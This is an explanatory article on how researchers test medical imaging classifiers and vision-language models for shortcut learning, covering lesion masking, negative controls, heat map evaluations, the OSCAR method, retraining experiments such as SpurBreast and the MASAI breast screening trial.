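Lotfinia and colleagues tested vision-language models by hiding the finding on 452 X-rays where its position was known. Because a model might react to any black patch, they also hid an irrelevant area of the same size, which in 322 cases was the mirror image of the diseased area on the other side of the chest. A model that reads the image correctly should change its answer when the finding is hidden and keep it when the irrelevant area is hidden. Both results are necessary, because a model that always gives the same answer will also keep it when the irrelevant area is hidden. LLaVA-Med-7B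 answered yes to everything, so it kept 100% of its answers whichever area was hidden.

Some systems now use the same check while they work. *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026) describes a University at Buffalo method that writes a report one region at a time and compares the model's output for the full X-ray with its output when the region is masked. If the model still predicts the finding with the region masked, the method treats this as a sign that the prediction may come from language patterns. For example, models often report fluid in the lungs when they detect an enlarged heart, because heart failure commonly causes both.

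That inference can be wrong, since fluid is more likely when the heart is enlarged. A disease may also leave signs outside the hidden region. An X-ray with a blacked-out region is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's answer may be a poor guide to how it classifies normal images. Painting plausible healthy tissue over the lesion, as Gurram did, avoids the blacked-out region but may leave traces of disease.

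### Changing one feature

Researchers can also leave the lesion alone and change a feature that should not matter. For example, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers on COVID-19 images and compared the effect with that of random edits of the same size. Because the patient stays the same, a change in the output cannot come from differences between patients.

A feature can have a large effect on one image but matter little overall. Suppose only 2% of images contain a marker, and removing it changes the classifier's answer on 30% of those images. Removing the markers then changes 0.6% of all answers. If every image had a marker, removing them would change 30%. Researchers therefore have to repeat the edit on many images and know how common the feature is.

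Editing an image works best when the feature is small and separate, such as a letter or a patch of ink. It works less well for a scanner's effect on contrast, which changes the whole image. An edit also tests only the feature that somebody thought to change.

### A target the image should not show

In a negative control, researchers train the same kind of network on the same images to predict something the images should not reveal, as Hill and colleagues did with beer and beans. An AUC clearly above 0.5 means that the network is using indirect cues, such as the hospital or the kind of patient. If the disease is associated with the same cues, a disease classifier could use them too.

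The choice of target determines which problems the test can reveal. Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random diagnosis, which exposed the leakage between slices of the same brain. But a random diagnosis is unrelated to the hospital, so it could not have exposed a network that recognised the hospital. A test for that needs a target that differs between hospitals, as drinking habits do.

Researchers can also be mistaken about what an image can show. Most radiologists would have considered a patient's recorded race a safe negative control for chest X-rays until Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could predict it from the images. A high score on a negative control therefore needs an explanation before anyone concludes that the data are faulty. A score near 0.5 suggests only that the data lack clues associated with that target.

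### Turning a trait up and down

The controls above show that a clue is available. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to tell whether a disease classifier's performance depends on such a clue. They focused on traits such as age, which an image reveals and which may have a real connection to the disease.

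Their networks have two outputs, one for the disease and one for the trait, that share the same earlier layers. During training, the disease output and the age output both adjust those layers. If *L*<sub>disease</sub> and *L*<sub>age</sub> are the penalties for errors on the two tasks, the combined adjustment follows the gradient

$$\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda \nabla L_{\text{age}}$$

Training makes the shared layers represent age more clearly when *λ* is positive and removes information about age from them when *λ* is negative. The researchers train networks with different values of *λ*. For each network, they measure how accurately age can be predicted from the shared layers and how much the errors in predicting disease differ between older and younger patients.

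If the difference in errors grows as the network represents age more strongly, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. If the difference stays the same, it has another cause. Brown and colleagues applied the test to X-rays and skin photographs and found cases in which shortcut learning did not cause the unequal performance.

The test requires a record of the trait for each patient. It also checks for unequal errors, so it could miss a shortcut that harms every age group equally. Forcing age out of the network may also remove signs of disease that are more common in older people, so a fall in accuracy might not show that the network used age improperly.

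### Why heat maps are weak evidence

Many developers skip these experiments and look at saliency maps, often called heat maps. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) note in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that hospital teams and outside reviewers increasingly inspect these maps before a classifier goes into use, and that a plausible map can accompany a wrong prediction.

The arithmetic behind one common kind of map shows its limits. Many convolutional networks end with a set of grids, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Let *A<sub>k</sub>(i, j)* be the value of grid *k* at position *(i, j)*, *w<sub>k</sub>* the weight the network gives that pattern for a disease, *N* the number of positions and *b* a constant. The network averages each grid and adds up the weighted results:

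$$\text{score} = b + \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)\right) = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} M(i,j)$$

Here the heat map, *M(i, j)*, is the sum of *w<sub>k</sub>A<sub>k</sub>(i, j)* over all patterns. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that such a map only divides the score among places in the image, so it is not independent evidence about the decision. It does not show whether the pattern found in the lung was pneumonia or the contrast of one hospital's scanner.

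Maps can reveal a shortcut that is visible and confined to one place. For *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), a radiologist graded 116 maps from a chest X-ray system on a five-point scale. The lowest grade meant that the map focused on unrelated anatomy or medical hardware. If many maps focus on hardware, the developers have good reason to investigate whether the system relies on it.

Heat maps are much less useful when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artificial clues in training images, so they knew which networks relied on the clues. They then tested whether several kinds of explanation, including heat maps, would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know about the clue. The explanations were ineffective, especially for clues that are hard to see,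 such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a clue when it did not. A heat map that shows no sign of a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the network isn't using one, and any shortcut a map does suggest needs to be checked by another method.

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a map can warn a doctor that a particular answer is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. When other radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, their marks fell inside the area 88.8% of the time.

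The researchers also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and tried to use this to separate correct positive answers from false ones. On the NIH images, the AUC for this task was 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, about what guessing would give. The networks' confidence did better, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the maps to a warning system based on confidence did not raise its AUC by more than about 0.01 at any hospital.

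In Hanoi, 56.6% of the first network's positive answers were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with maps most concentrated on the chest lowered it to 50.3%. On the NIH images, selecting by map raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. So a rule about maps that one hospital developed on its own patients could mislead another hospital. Some NIH "errors" may be mistakes in the labels, which were taken from reports, but the Hanoi labels came from five radiologists. The measure of concentration was also crude, because it would count a map centred on the wrong lung as concentrated on the chest.

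### Maps against average anatomy

A map can mark the right place even if the model has not found the disease there. Fluid around the lungs usually collects at the bottom of the chest, so a map that always marked that area would often be right. A fair test compares the map with a template that marks the finding's average position in other patients, regardless of the image.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad made this comparison in 2026 for four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5). They used three public datasets and an extra group of patients with collapsed lungs. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps") that the maps were no more accurate than the average template on typical cases, but that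 MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did use the image to locate the finding on atypical cases, where it differed clearly from the average.

The result on typical cases does not prove that the models ignored the image, because a model that finds the disease and a template that always marks the usual place will mark the same area. Only atypical cases can distinguish the two. In *XGLASS* (2026), a study of finding the relevant slices in CT scans, an average-location template had a success rate of 0.453 for its ten top-ranked slices overall, but 0.151 when the disease was in an unusual place.

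Two radiologists also judged the Hyderabad maps on 124 cases. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that MAIRA-2's maps overlapped more with the areas radiologists had marked, but the two radiologists rated MedGemma's higher, possibly because they preferred broader maps that included the tissue around the lesion. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggested that the models may make the diagnosis first and then use it to place the map, since removing information about the diagnosis made the maps less accurate. If so, the map depends partly on the answer and can't explain how the model reached it.

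*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found an even weaker connection. It measured how much of MedGemma's attention (the weights the model places on parts of its input) fell inside the box around the true finding on 637 X-rays. The share was 3.7%, compared with 4.2% for a box shifted to one side and about 5% for boxes placed at random. However, maps from two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers matched the disease better than shuffled maps did, so the failure does not extend to every network or kind of map.

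### Making maps measurable

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test to replace the inspection of single maps. The method, OSCAR, compares three networks. The first is the disease classifier being tested. The second is trained to detect the same disease, using data in which a trait such as sex is not associated with the label. The third is trained to predict the trait itself.

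OSCAR divides every test image into regions and ranks them by their importance on each network's heat map. It then combines the ranks over all images into one ranking per network. If the suspect classifier uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the network that predicts sex.

Some resemblance is likely anyway, because both networks look at the same bodies. OSCAR therefore also calculates a partial correlation, which removes the part of the resemblance that the balanced disease network shares. If *S* is the suspect, *T* the network that predicts the trait, *B* the balanced network and *r* the correlation between two rankings, the standard formula is:

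$$r_{ST \cdot B} = \frac{r_{ST} - r_{SB}\, r_{TB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SB}^2)(1-r_{TB}^2)}}$$

For example, suppose the suspect's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with the trait network's and 0.6 with the balanced network's, and those two networks' rankings have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The partial correlation is then 0.4/0.69, or about 0.58, so most of the suspect's resemblance to the trait network remains. If the suspect's correlation with the trait network were only 0.3, the partial correlation would be zero.

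Achara and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations stayed stable when they retrained the networks with other seeds, and changed with the strength of the association between trait and label in the training data. Reducing the influence of the regions OSCAR identified also narrowed the gap between the worst-served group and the others, which is better evidence than the correlations alone.

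OSCAR can detect a shortcut that people cannot see, because no one has to recognise anything in the map. But someone still has to name the trait and record it for each patient. Two networks can also rank the same regions highly while responding to different features in them. The lower chest, for instance, might reveal both a patient's sex and fluid around the lungs.

### Retraining without the shortcut

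A more direct test is to remove the association from the training data and retrain the network. If the new network does much better on images where the clue is uninformative, the old one relied on the clue.

*SpurBreast*, built for experiments of this kind, consists of slices from breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients at one hospital. The classifier must tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. In one training set, all the slices with a tumour came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and all the others came from 3-tesla scanners, a difference that people cannot see in the images. In another, the slices with a tumour were the right way up and the others were upside down. The table gives the accuracy of two kinds of network.

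| Associated with the label in training | Tuning images, same association | Test images, no association |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (400 training patients) | 75–76% | 77–81% |
| Scanner's magnetic field | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% |
| Patient's ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |

The networks trained without an association scored second-lowest on the tuning images and highest on the test images. Anyone choosing by the tuning scores would have picked networks that had learned almost nothing about tumours. The number of training images does not explain the difference. The networks misled by the magnetic field were trained on 9,562 images, while networks trained on only 6,490 images without an association scored 77% to 79% on the test images. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern.

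The association with the label was just as complete in the training sets for ethnicity and menopause, but it did much less harm, probably because these traits were harder for the networks to recognise in the images.

Completely removing an association can mean discarding most of the data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways to keep the data while preventing networks from using the association as a shortcut. They selected chest X-rays so that 95% of the training images showed either a man with fluid around the lungs or a woman without it. They tested the networks on images with no association between sex and fluid, and on images where the association was reversed.

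| Training method | AUC, no association | AUC, reversed | Sex predicted from the features used for disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing shows the network rare combinations, such as women with fluid, more often. Adversarial training penalises the network when a second classifier can predict the patient's sex from its internal features. The distance correlation and mutual information methods, each named after a measure of statistical dependence, keep separate features for disease and sex and penalise any dependence between them.

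The ordinary network's fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the recovery after rebalancing, are strong evidence that the network relied on the patient's sex. After rebalancing, the features used for disease still predicted sex better than the 50% expected from guessing, much as Bender and colleagues' balanced network still carried information about the device. Even so, the rebalanced network did almost as well on the reversed test as the networks that had lost nearly all information about sex.

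The methods in this comparison require each patient's sex. Boland and colleagues tried to avoid such labels by training a "teacher" network on a fifth of the images, all without the artificial mark, then training a second network on the rest, partly to match the teacher at every depth. When the mark was a square with a 95% association with a collapsed lung, the gap in sensitivity between cases with and without it was 91 points after ordinary training and 9 points with the teacher. Two established methods did no better than ordinary training, with gaps of 95 and 98 points. When the mark was diffuse noise, the teacher reduced the gap only from 94 points to 37. Choosing clean images for the teacher also required knowing about the mark.

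Retraining is also limited as a test because it produces a different network. If the score does not change when the developers remove one clue, the new network may have replaced it with another. Müller and Berens cite this risk and did not try to remove every shortcut. A fall in the score is ambiguous too, because removing the clue may also have removed useful images or real signs of disease. The test is most convincing when the networks' scores recover on images where the clue can't help them, as in SpurBreast.

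In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. They reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail.

### Trials in use

All these tests use stored images. A trial in a clinic measures what happens when staff use the classifier on new patients, including effects that an AUC doesn't measure. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, one network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% on the NIH images to 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC there was still above 0.82. The network ranked the Stanford patients well, but the threshold chosen on NIH images was wrong for them, so a clinic using it there would have missed almost every case.

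The largest study of this kind is MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden. It assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whom to call back.

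Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It concerns interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Many are cancers that the screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
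| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups was 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be lower or somewhat higher than without it. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it did. Radiologists also did about 44% fewer readings with AI.

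Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 338/420, or 80.5%. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Earlier treatment may help many of the women with these extra cancers, but some of the cancers might never have caused symptoms, and the trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

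Because the women were assigned to the two procedures at random, the groups should have been alike in age, health and everything else that affects cancer risk. Unlike any score on stored images, the differences in detection and workload are therefore good evidence about the whole procedure, which consists of the software, the radiologists and the rule for dividing the work between them.

The radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings, which would be hard to explain if the software's scores and marks had contained no useful information about who had cancer. But the trial did not test which features that information came from. A score that depended partly on the density of the breast tissue, or on signs of how the clinic took the image, could still have directed the radiologists' attention well enough to help. Because the radiologists made the final decision, they could also have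 corrected some of the software's mistakes.

The trial used one software system and one type of mammography machine, in one country. A shortcut that depended on that machine would have worked throughout the trial but could fail when a clinic replaced its equipment. Doctors can justify using the same procedure under the same conditions without knowing what rule the software learned. To predict how the software would perform with a new machine, they would need another trial or tests that change the image or the training data.
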